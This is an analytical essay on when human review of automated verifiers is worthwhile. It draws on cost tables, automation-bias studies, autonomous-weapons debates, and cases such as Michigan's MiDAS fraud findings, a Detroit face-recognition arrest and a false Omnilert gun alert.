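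Repeated hoaxes would multiply these costs, but it might still be unsafe to ignore the next picture. Even if only one report in 100 were real, the chance that the next one was real would be 1%, ten times the 0.1% threshold. Network Rail would do better to shorten each halt, for example with a camera that shows the bridge within a minute.

### The arrest over screenshots

*'No one verified the evidence'* (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2026) describes a nurse in Naples, Florida, who spent time in jail over a text message that she says her former boyfriend fabricated with AI. In November 2024 she called the police during an argument with him. He accused her of attacking him, though she says he scratched and slapped himself, and officers arrested her for battery. A judge released her on condition that she not contact him. He later produced an insulting message that appeared to be from her, and officers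 arrested her again for breaking that condition.

Accounts differ on how long the message kept her in jail. Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, attribute two days in jail to the alleged fabrication. The television station WFTV reports 24 hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1379* quotes a local newspaper, the *Naples Press*, which counted two nights after two arrests. Most likely, each arrest led to about one night in jail, and only the second night was due to the message.

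The use of AI is also unproven. The former boyfriend denies creating the message, according to LaGrone, and anyone can fake a screenshot without AI. But the nurse told LaGrone that nobody could produce the original message, only screenshots. WFTV reports that phone company records later proved her right. The nurse also says a judge doubted anyone would knowingly send a message that could get them arrested. The phone records are better evidence than the judge's doubt, because people sometimes break such orders.

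She was free again within a day or two, but prosecutors took eight months to drop the charge over the message. A jury acquitted her of battery in December 2025. She told LaGrone that the experience had made her think of suicide for the first time. Compensation could cover her lawyer's fees and lost wages, but not that distress.

Based on the published accounts, waiting would probably have been better. The message reportedly contained insults, not threats, and WFTV says officers arrested her at a court hearing, so she was not in hiding. The no-contact order could have stayed in force while investigators examined the former boyfriend's phone and requested the phone company's records. Those records might not have settled the matter if the message was supposedly sent through an internet app, but his phone should have held more evidence than a screenshot.

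Waiting is riskier when the order protects someone from serious violence. If a message threatens to kill the recipient that night, police may need to act before they can authenticate it. They could move the recipient somewhere safe or post an officer nearby, which would protect the recipient without jailing someone who might be innocent.

Rob D'Ovidio, who teaches AI forensics at Drexel University, told Pradelli and Mettendorf that people should "distrust until we verify". This is good advice for an arrest over a screenshot, but it would have been bad for the bridge, where Network Rail had to act before it could verify the picture. Whether to trust or distrust evidence while checking it depends on which mistake would do less harm.

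### When the interim measure does the damage

Any detention before trial is formally temporary, including the nurse's, so calling a measure "interim" doesn't make it harmless. A payment hold can also do lasting damage. The next table uses the earlier example of the seller whom the platform is 92% sure is a fraudster. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the bank's reply will settle the question, that a hold prevents all further theft, and that a hold costs an honest seller 20.

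| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the account open for good | 92% × 100 = 92 |
| Close the account now | 8% × 900 = 72 |
| Wait for the bank's reply without a hold | 92% × 10 = 9.2 |
| Hold payments until the bank replies | 8% × 20 = 1.6 |

The hold is clearly the best choice here, but it is worth using only if an honest seller loses less than about 115 from it. If the hold made her miss the rent and lose her home, she could lose 900 or more, as much as from a wrongful closure. The average loss from the hold would then be at least 72, and waiting without a hold would be far better.

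The harm from a hold usually grows with time, often unevenly. A seller may manage for two days and then be unable to pay her staff on the third. The platform can limit the harm by holding only the disputed payment, releasing enough for essential bills, and setting a deadline that falls before the harm becomes serious. It must also decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If the hold continues by default, a missed e-mail from the bank can turn it into a closure that nobody decided on.

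## The argument for human review, premise by premise

A hold on a seller's payments is useful only if somebody finds out during the hold whether the suspicion is correct. Two separate arguments support giving this task to a person who can block an irreversible action. One is that human review prevents serious mistakes. The other is that people have a right to a human decision even if a machine would be more accurate.

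### The argument from accuracy

In its strongest form, this argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated verifiers make mistakes, and an attacker can choose where they make them.
2. Nobody can fully undo some of the actions that follow from those mistakes.
3. A human reviewer catches mistakes that the verifier misses.
4. The harm this prevents is greater than the cost of review and delay.
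5. Those actions should therefore wait for human review.

The argument covers only irreversible actions, such as arresting someone, wiping a computer or closing an account for good. Software could still impose a short hold without human review, and nobody would have to read every refund claim. The argument also doesn't require people to be better than machines at judging photographs. The mistakes it concerns are a verifier flagging an honest person's evidence as fake or accepting fabricated evidence against an innocent person.

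### Machines may err less than people

People also make mistakes, often more than machines do. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, people judged 60.8% of the pictures of receipts correctly, compared with 90.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. This comparison understates the model's advantage, because its only mistakes were missed fakes and most of the pictures it judged were fakes. On an even mix of real and fake pictures, it would have scored about 94%.

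The same objection comes up in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A 2013 United Nations report by Christof Heyns, then its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, sets out the case for such weapons, although Heyns urged great caution. Their defenders compare them with the soldiers who would otherwise decide. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a civilian may shoot out of fear, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if somebody fires at it. If robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, armies might have a duty to use them.

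The choice is usually between a verifier alone and a verifier with a reviewer. A reviewer who can only block account closures can't cause a wrongful closure, though she may block a justified one. Average error rates are also a poor guide when an attacker has searched for an input that the verifier misjudges. Heyns warns that others could hack or spoof autonomous weapons, and that even an unlikely error could be catastrophic.

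Automation can also increase the number of mistakes while reducing the error rate. Heyns points out that even if each war caused fewer casualties, the total could still rise, because governments might go to war more readily. Something similar could happen when platforms close sellers' accounts. If a platform's staff close 10,000 accounts a year and 5% belong to honest sellers, they harm 500 honest sellers. If cheap software closes 100,000 accounts a year and only 1% belong to honest sellers, it harms 1,000.

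### Attacks that outrun a person

Some attacks are over before a person can read the alert, which is a good reason to automate the fast part of a response. But that part is often a reversible step, such as disconnecting a suspect computer, and a person can decide on anything drastic afterwards.

*Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would allow full autonomy for some defensive systems that attack objects, but restrict it for lethal weapons and for future weapons that could seriously endanger peace. A system that shoots down incoming missiles has no time for human review, and a mistake may destroy only a machine, provided the system can distinguish missiles from aircraft carrying people.

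Automation can sometimes also remove the need for haste. The soldier in Heyns's example has to decide quickly because his own life is at risk, but a robot can wait. Police who receive a report of a gunman could send in a camera before any officer has to decide whether to shoot.

When an irreversible response can't wait for review, people can only decide beforehand when the system may act. This is a weaker safeguard than review, because the people who set the conditions haven't seen the case. For example, a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

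### What a reviewer has to add

The weakest premise is that a human reviewer catches mistakes the automated verifier misses. An innocent person's case reaches the reviewer only if the verifier has wrongly accepted the evidence against them, and the same evidence may mislead the reviewer too.

In SLED-1400, the picture test described earlier, people's errors correlated only weakly with the models' errors. This is encouraging, but the study could not test whether people would have corrected a false accusation, because the models flagged no authentic photographs.

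Reviewers may also accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. This tendency is called automation bias, and the next section covers the experiments on it. A model's explanation may not help a reviewer resist this bias, because many explanations would fit almost any photograph and give the reviewer little to check. When GPT-5.1 called a picture real, 96% of its explanations used stock phrases, such as "textures look natural", instead of naming a specific feature. The figure was 79% for Qwen3-VL, 45% for each Gemini model and 14% for people.

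People bring some knowledge that the models rarely use. Roughly one in five human explanations relied on intuition or everyday experience, such as having seen the same damage while doing laundry. But practice alone didn't make the participants more accurate. They were right 63.2% of the time on their first five pictures and 64.2% on their last five, a difference that could be due to chance.

The best reply to all these doubts is that a reviewer can run an independent test instead of relying on how the evidence looks. For example, she can phone the supplier named on a receipt and ask whether the sale took place.

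### What review costs and saves

Suppose a platform is 80% sure that a seller has used fabricated receipts. As in the previous section, closing an honest seller's account costs 900 and leaving a fraudster's account open costs 100. A hold with human review costs 10, and the platform then follows the reviewer's decision. If the reviewer is wrong about 10% of honest sellers and 10% of fraudsters, the average cost is

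10 + (20% × 10% × 900) + (80% × 10% × 100) = 36

The next table compares this with the other choices. The row for lay viewers is based on their error rates on SLED-1400 (35.8% on authentic pictures and 34.6% on synthetic ones) and the assumption that a seller is guilty exactly when the receipts are fake. In the last row, the reviewer is wrong in 10% of the cases she investigates, but approves half of the closures without investigating.

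| Choice | Wrongful closures | Missed fraud | Hold and review | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the account at once | 180 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Take no action | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Review with 10% error | 18 | 8 | 10 | 36 |
| Review at lay viewers' error rates | 64 | 28 | 10 | 102 |
| Review with half of closures approved unread | 99 | 4 | 10 | 113 |

Review is by far the best choice if the reviewer is accurate, but at lay viewers' error rates it is worse than taking no action. For receipts alone, where people were especially suspicious of authentic pictures, the cost would be about 126. If a reviewer makes both kinds of error equally often, review is better than no action only when her error rate is below about 27%. Deference can also cancel the benefit of review, since the reviewer with a 10% error rate does no better than no action if she approves more than about 29% of closures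 unread.

A platform could limit the damage by treating a lay reviewer's opinion as evidence instead of following it automatically. If she says the receipts are fake, the probability of guilt rises from 80% to about 88%, still below the 90% needed to justify closing the account. If she says they are real, it falls to about 68%. The platform should leave the account open in either case, so her opinion doesn't affect the decision and the 10 spent on review is wasted.

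The value of review therefore depends on what the reviewer can find out from sources other than the item itself. A reviewer who phones the supplier might reduce her error rate to 10%, but one who only examines the picture the detector analyzed probably can't.

Even with a 10% error rate, review has the lowest expected loss only when the probability of guilt is between about 56% and 98%. At 99%, the expected loss is 9 for closing the account at once and about 21 for review. The objection that machines may be more accurate succeeds in such cases, provided the 99% is correct and still holds when somebody is trying to fool the verifier. At the lay error rates, review has the lowest expected loss only between about 86% and 93%.

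### Too many cases to read

Large platforms can't have people read every flagged item. If software flags a million items a year and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the reviews take about 83,000 hours, the work of roughly 50 full-time employees. Five minutes is also rarely enough to phone a supplier and get an answer.

However, the argument applies only to irreversible actions. If 2% of those flags would lead to one, about 12 employees could spend an hour on each of the 20,000 cases. Other actions can go ahead without prior review if they do little harm. For example, if a wrongful hold costs an honest seller 20 and the platform is 80% sure of fraud, the expected loss from each hold is 20% of 20, or 4, which is less than a review would cost.

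An attacker could still overwhelm the reviewers with fabricated reports, so the platform needs a rule for cases that nobody has time to examine. At 80% certainty, the expected loss is 80 from dropping the case and 180 from closing the account. The platform should therefore drop unexamined cases by default. This gives fraudsters a reason to flood the queue, but it protects honest sellers from losing their accounts when that happens.

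### Alternatives to review beforehand

The platform could close accounts at once and let sellers appeal. The harm to honest sellers would then be 180, minus whatever the appeals repair. To match the 36 for good review, appeals would have to repair 80% of that harm, without counting the cost of hearing them. That is possible if most sellers appeal and the platform reopens their accounts within a day, but no appeal can repair the harm if police have shot the wrong person. The United Nations report suggests recording every lethal use of autonomous weapons and reviewing all the footage afterwards. This could expose a faulty system and prevent later deaths, but it can't help the people already killed.

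A second verifier would be cheaper than a person. If it were wrong about 10% of the honest sellers and 10% of the fraudsters that the first verifier flagged, the average cost would be 26 plus a little for computing. But if it repeated the first verifier's mistake for 60% of those honest sellers, the cost would be 116, and taking no action would be better. Such shared errors are a real risk, as the SLED models showed.

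The second machine could check a different source, though. A program that checks the supplier's computer system for a record of issuing the receipt should share few errors with an image detector, and it could be as accurate as a person who checks by phone. The argument from accuracy therefore supports an independent test more directly than it supports a human reviewer. It supports using a person only where the test needs one, for example to interview a witness or inspect a flooded kitchen.

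A verifier could also decide the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to people. With the costs above and a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, the platform would drop cases that score below about 56%, close accounts that score above about 98% and refer the rest. If a wrongful closure cost 9,000 instead of 900, the upper limit would rise to about 99.8%. Referring only the doubtful cases saves a lot of work if the scores are well calibrated, but the SLED models almost never answered "unsure" and were overconfident. An attacker can also push a score out of the referral range. *Can You Trust What You See?* proposes a tiered system that combines people and models. Such a system would be safer if it also sent reviewers a random sample of the models' high-confidence verdicts.

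Compensation works mainly by making the platform pay for harm that it could otherwise ignore. If it had to pay in full for every mistake, it would be in its own interest to wait until it was 90% sure. But this works only if victims can claim. Heyns doubts that it is fair to expect victims of autonomous weapons to sue, because they would often have to do so from abroad and without enough money. He favours payments that don't depend on a lawsuit, such as those some states in the international force in Afghanistan made for civilian deaths even where nobody had established a violation of the laws of war. No payment makes up for a death, however, so compensation can only supplement review.

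### The right to a human decision

If a program can make the necessary enquiries, accuracy alone may not require a person. Another argument for requiring one is that anyone who faces force or punishment has a right to a decision by someone who can understand reasons and answer for the result.

The United Nations report makes this argument about weapons but does not limit it to them. According to Heyns, most legal and moral codes assume that people should make decisions to kill or "to subject people to other grave consequences". He asks whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they would save lives on average. If it is, he writes, no level of technical competence can justify these weapons.

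Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, describes two versions of the argument. In the first, whoever decides has a duty to make a considered and informed judgement, without which killing is unlawful. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that justice in general requires a person to weigh the evidence and consider other interpretations of it. In the second, the target has a right to a chance to appeal to another person's humanity.

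The nurse jailed over a text message in Florida had that chance. She says a judge expressed doubt about the message. That doubt concerned human motives, which a judge can reasonably be asked to consider and an image detector doesn't measure, but it did not end her case quickly.

Accountability is the more practical part of the argument. Heyns observes that robots have no moral agency, so nobody can hold them responsible for a death. Responsibility might fall on programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the soldiers who deploy the weapon or political leaders, and each may have an excuse. A commander, for example, is normally liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. This test is hard to apply when the subordinate is software he doesn't understand. After a wrongful arrest, a police force could blame the company that sold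 the verifier, and the company could blame the way officers used it. If an official must make the decision and give reasons for it, the victim has at least one person to question.

Delegating force to autonomous weapons may also affect the people who use them. *Crimes of Dispassion* replies to scholars who consider these weapons potentially more humane. It argues that the weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, and erode moral restraint by making killing routine and officially authorised.

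Governments disagree about how firmly to protect human control. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN committee supported a call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The following month, a conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of a binding text. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding text and insists that machines must never make life-or-death decisions. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups list the erosion of accountability among their reasons for seeking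 a treaty.

### Critics of the dignity argument

Campaigners often express the right to a human decision in terms of dignity. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons can't understand the value of a life and that they reduce people to data points. Kahn (2022) uses the name "Prohibitionism" for the view that such weapons are therefore unacceptable, and grants that its premises are intuitive and its policy implications clear.

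Critics reply that the appeal to dignity doesn't explain why it matters that a machine makes the decision. According to Sharkey, the main critic is Dieter Birnbacher, who uses "dignity" for a set of basic individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated. He agrees that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in constant dread, but says remotely controlled missiles and drones can do the same. He also denies that an attack is humiliating simply because a machine chose the target. Saxton adds that war generally compromises dignity, whoever makes the decisions, though he still wants enough human control for somebody to be accountable.

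In ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), Pop questions the argument from dignity. As Sharkey summarises Pop's view, if dignity means the ability to make one's own choices, any force that harms a person violates it. If it means a high rank that all people share, being killed by a lesser entity might be degrading, but opponents of autonomous weapons haven't made that argument. Pop suggests leaving dignity out of the debate until people agree on what it means.

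These criticisms weaken the claim about dignity more than the claim about accountability. Whatever dignity means, a person under arrest can benefit from telling an official what the evidence leaves out and from being able to question that official later. But this benefit has limits. If an autonomous system would mistakenly kill 5 people where human decision-makers would mistakenly kill 50, it is hard to justify the 45 additional deaths by saying that a person should make the decision. Heyns's claim that no improvement in accuracy could matter therefore seems too strong. For arrests and deportations, the conflict between accuracy and human control is usually less severe, because an official can use the machine's findings and still make the decision.

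The argument also applies to fewer decisions than the argument from accuracy. It clearly covers arrest, deportation and lethal force. A company that closes a seller's account is less clearly punishing her, although a seller who depends on the account for her income has a good claim to an explanation from a person.

### Reviewers who absorb the blame

A human reviewer can make an organisation look accountable even when the reviewer has no real control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

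One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had also ignored persistent trouble with clogged filters, and workers had instructions to test valves in a way that cut corners.

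Early news reports mostly blamed human error. A presidential commission identified systemic problems but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that focus on them and leave out the designers, managers and regulators who shaped what they could see and do.

The same could happen to an employee who has to approve 400 account closures in an eight-hour shift. She has 72 seconds to decide each one from a score and a small picture, and her manager may ask why her approval rate is low. If a closure ruins an honest seller, the company can point out that a person made the decision. The seller can blame that person, but nobody who understood the case decided it. This arrangement fails by both arguments, since the employee has no time to discover anything new and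 no real power over the decisions she is supposed to answer for.

The objection is a reason to give reviewers real control rather than remove them. A reviewer needs time to investigate, access to evidence from outside the file and the authority to stop an action without being penalised. The people who design her job should also share the responsibility. The United Nations report suggests assigning responsibility for autonomous weapons before anyone uses them, and possibly splitting it among several parties. For account closures, the manager who sets a quota of 400 a shift could answer for the mistakes that reviewers make at that speed.

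## How well human review works in practice

A company's policy might use the same words for an employee who approves 400 account closures in a shift and an investigator who spends an hour phoning suppliers before deciding on a single closure. An outsider needs conditions that can be checked to tell them apart.

### Five conditions

Human review is effective if the reviewer has information that doesn't come from the item under review or the automated verifier, time to use that information, the competence to judge it, the authority to refuse approval, and no penalty for refusing. The table gives one way to check each condition.

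| Condition | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Independent information | Whether case files record a source other than the item and the verifier's output |
| Time | Minutes spent per case, compared with how long the necessary enquiries take |
| Competence | Results on test cases with known answers |
| Authority to refuse | Whether a refusal stops the action, including action by other people |
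| No penalty for refusing | Whether targets, pay and appraisals treat a justified refusal as well as an approval |

A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a reviewer approves everything without thinking. If only 2% of a verifier's flags are wrong, a perfect reviewer refuses 2% of them. But a reviewer who approved all of 500 such flags would almost certainly have missed at least one error, because the chance that all 500 were right is about 0.004%.

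### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of commission if she closes an honest seller's account because the verifier wrongly flagged a receipt. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged receipt because the verifier passed it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors of commission among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or under, had some university education and had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

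When the algorithm was wrong and the participants could see all the features they needed, civilians switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. The study's lower figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, are shares of all the easier trials with algorithmic advice, including trials where the advice was right.

The cadets' training might explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is barely better than chance. However, practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for other differences.

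Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct algorithmic advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. The trials counted probably include those in which participants agreed with the advice from the start and so had nothing to reject. The study counts 1,592 easier trials in which civilians received algorithmic advice, close to the total of about 1,560 expected if none were left out.

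Both groups changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm, so a reviewer might defer to a colleague as readily as to a machine. Only the cadets paid attention to how well tested the source was, switching nearly twice as often for one that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing.

Other studies suggest that people defer less when they know the work and have a reason to do it well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks did find automation bias, but it was much weaker. The survey's subtotals for the nine studies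 don't quite add up.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took a little extra work. A platform creates the same problem if it requires a written reason only when a reviewer refuses a closure.

A more accurate verifier can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people failed to catch mistakes more often with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. After seeing 300 correct flags in a row, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

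Judges also sometimes depart from an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice in court, reports that judges followed the recommendations of the PSA, a US risk score, 70% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often the score changed a decision, because a judge might have reached the same decision without it. In a laboratory study in the same review, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

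Overriding the algorithm does not always improve decisions. *Man and machine* reports that some judges outperform the algorithm, but that some departures from its advice may reflect bias against black defendants. An organisation that only counts overrides can't tell a reviewer with good judgement from a prejudiced one.

### People and machines compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measures differences in performance with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the results and corrects for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation.

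People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where participants chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or refusing an action.

How well people and AI performed together depended strongly on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

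Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. Both used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. People who could hardly recognise a fake review were probably no better at recognising when a verdict about one was wrong.

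In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values are less certain than the pattern.

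Human review may still be worthwhile despite these averages, because they measure performance on a task, and the two kinds of mistake can have very different costs. Suppose a verifier flags 1,000 sellers, of whom 950 are fraudsters and 50 are honest. As in the earlier examples, closing an honest seller's account costs 900, leaving a fraudster's open costs 100, and each review costs 10.

| Choice | Correct decisions | Honest sellers closed | Fraudsters left open | Total cost |
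|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close every flagged account | 95% | 50 | 0 | 45,000 |
| Review, with 10% error on each group | 90% | 5 | 95 | 24,000 |

In these experiments, human review made the combined system less accurate but almost halved the cost. The experiments used ordinary mistakes, not inputs that an attacker had chosen because the AI misjudged them.

The meta-analyses are evidence against asking a person to repeat a task that the machine does better, such as judging the same picture. But a reviewer who has information the machine lacks, for example from phoning the supplier, may still judge the case better.

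### Green's critique of oversight policies

Many governments require a person to oversee an algorithm without showing that the person can do it. Green (2021, final version 2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He found that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. This second problem is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone", though Green is more concerned with the algorithms that governments adopt because a person is supposedly in charge.

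Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Green has made a similar point about private companies. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises his comments on Google's bans of Gmail accounts. He says the human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at evaluating such decisions anyway.

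A defender of human review could argue that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little training and no stake in the result. The weaker effects among experts and the cadets' results support this argument. But it justifies human review only when someone has shown that the reviewers are competent, which is close to what Green asks for.

TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, shares many of Green's doubts. It rejects the assumptions that human operators know what to do, are able to do it and will have "fitting intentions", and that explaining a system's output necessarily improves oversight. Its remedy is less radical than Green's and includes measures organisations can take to make oversight effective. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that AI agents need more than a person in the loop. It discusses auditing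 agents after the event, monitoring them while they work, and steering them.

Green's demand for evidence seems right for irreversible actions, but an agency would have to keep testing even after a successful trial, because reviewers may be less careful a year later and fraudsters may change their methods. Public approval also does little for someone the algorithm has wrongly flagged, who still needs a person to look at her case.

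### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. MiDAS decided many cases alone and referred others to investigators. People often quote an error rate of 93% for the automated decisions and 44% for those that involved staff.

The two figures come from different reviews. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% figure in December 2016, when the state had examined only some of the cases, and the Associated Press (2017) reported that it applied to decisions made by the computer. The agency published its complete results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). It had reversed 85% of 40,195 findings made by the computer alone and 44% of 22,589 findings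 in cases that went to an investigator. These two rates are the fair comparison because they come from the same review.

Even that comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because nobody assigned the cases at random. The program may have referred cases with stronger evidence to investigators, which would have made their findings more reliable whatever they did. Or it may have referred the most doubtful ones, which would hide some of the investigators' contribution. The boundary between the groups is also unclear. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) put the number of cases with some staff involvement at roughly 28,000.

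The review also covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so its figures leave out anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations sent to investigators were wrong, the same share as among the computer's findings. If investigators cleared 73 of those 85 people and upheld the rest of the accusations, 12 of the remaining 27 findings would be wrong, or 44%. The figure is therefore consistent with investigators stopping most false accusations, but also with their stopping none and receiving accusations that were more often correct.

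The agency later withdrew about 9,900, or 44%, of the fraud findings that a person had supposedly checked. That rate is still far too high, and it excludes 4,955 cases that people had already settled by appealing.

According to the agency, most of the people whose MiDAS fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Wage records can reveal an overpayment, but an investigator usually has to ask the person to find out whether they lied or misunderstood a form.

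As part of the agency's remedy, trained staff have decided every fraud case since August 2015. A spokesman told Michigan Public that they contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. When the agency published its review, it didn't include a comparable error rate for the new procedure. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all appealed agency decisions, including those that didn't involve fraud. The agency noted that hearings often bring out facts it had never received.

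### An arrest after a face-recognition match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop after a face-recognition program matched his old driving-licence photograph to a blurred picture from the shop's CCTV. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

People had checked the match before Williams was arrested. An examiner chose his photograph from the program's list of candidates, and a security contractor for the shop then picked it out of a set of six. But the contractor had only watched the same CCTV footage and had not seen the theft itself, so her choice added almost no independent information.

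Even an eyewitness would have been a weaker check than usual, because a face-recognition search picks out the people in a database who look most like the thief. If one person in 100,000 looks enough like the thief to fool a witness, a database of ten million photographs contains about 100 such people, and the program is designed to find them. A witness who then says that the man in the photograph looks like the thief is mostly confirming the resemblance the program has already measured.

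In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone on the basis of a face-recognition match alone. They also agreed not to put a matched person in a photo line-up without independent evidence linking that person to the crime, such as a phone record placing them near the scene. A rule that only required another person to look at the photograph would not have protected Williams.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

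On 20 October 2025, a security system called Omnilert flagged a bag of crisps held by a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland as a possible gun. The system searches school camera images for objects that look like firearms, and trained staff then decide whether to call the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the following times.

| Time | Event |
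|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

The reviewers reached the right decision within two minutes, probably from the pictures alone, so independent information isn't always necessary. But their decision didn't stop the police response, and the officers drew their guns on the student.

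The state's inspector general for education investigated what went wrong, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, including the principal, who opened it from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone. Viewing an alert this way makes it easy to miss a later message that cancels it. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

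School officials told investigators that they had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the inspector general couldn't confirm this because nobody produced attendance records. The report recommended holding regular training, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same information.

Fewer than 1% of the system's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. An unreviewed alert was therefore a very weak reason to send armed officers. The school system could send alerts to the reviewers first and to everyone else only after the reviewers confirm them. In a real emergency, this might delay the response by about two minutes, which is a serious drawback if somebody is about to shoot. A change with smaller drawbacks would be for a cancellation to replace the original picture on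 every phone.

Police defended their actions. The headline of WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* suggests that officers at the scene came to doubt the alert. By then they had already pointed guns at the student, who is now in therapy, according to his grandfather.

### Three military warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had reached the computers that ran the live displays. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which reported no missiles. They established within minutes that there was no attack, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

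The data was designed to look like an attack, so studying the screens more carefully would not have helped. The officers needed reports that had not passed through the faulty computers, and they could get them directly. They had just enough time, and commanders could recall the fighters sent as a precaution.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that monitored satellite data for signs of an American attack. The system reported one missile launch, then four more. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack because any missiles would take time to come into view. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

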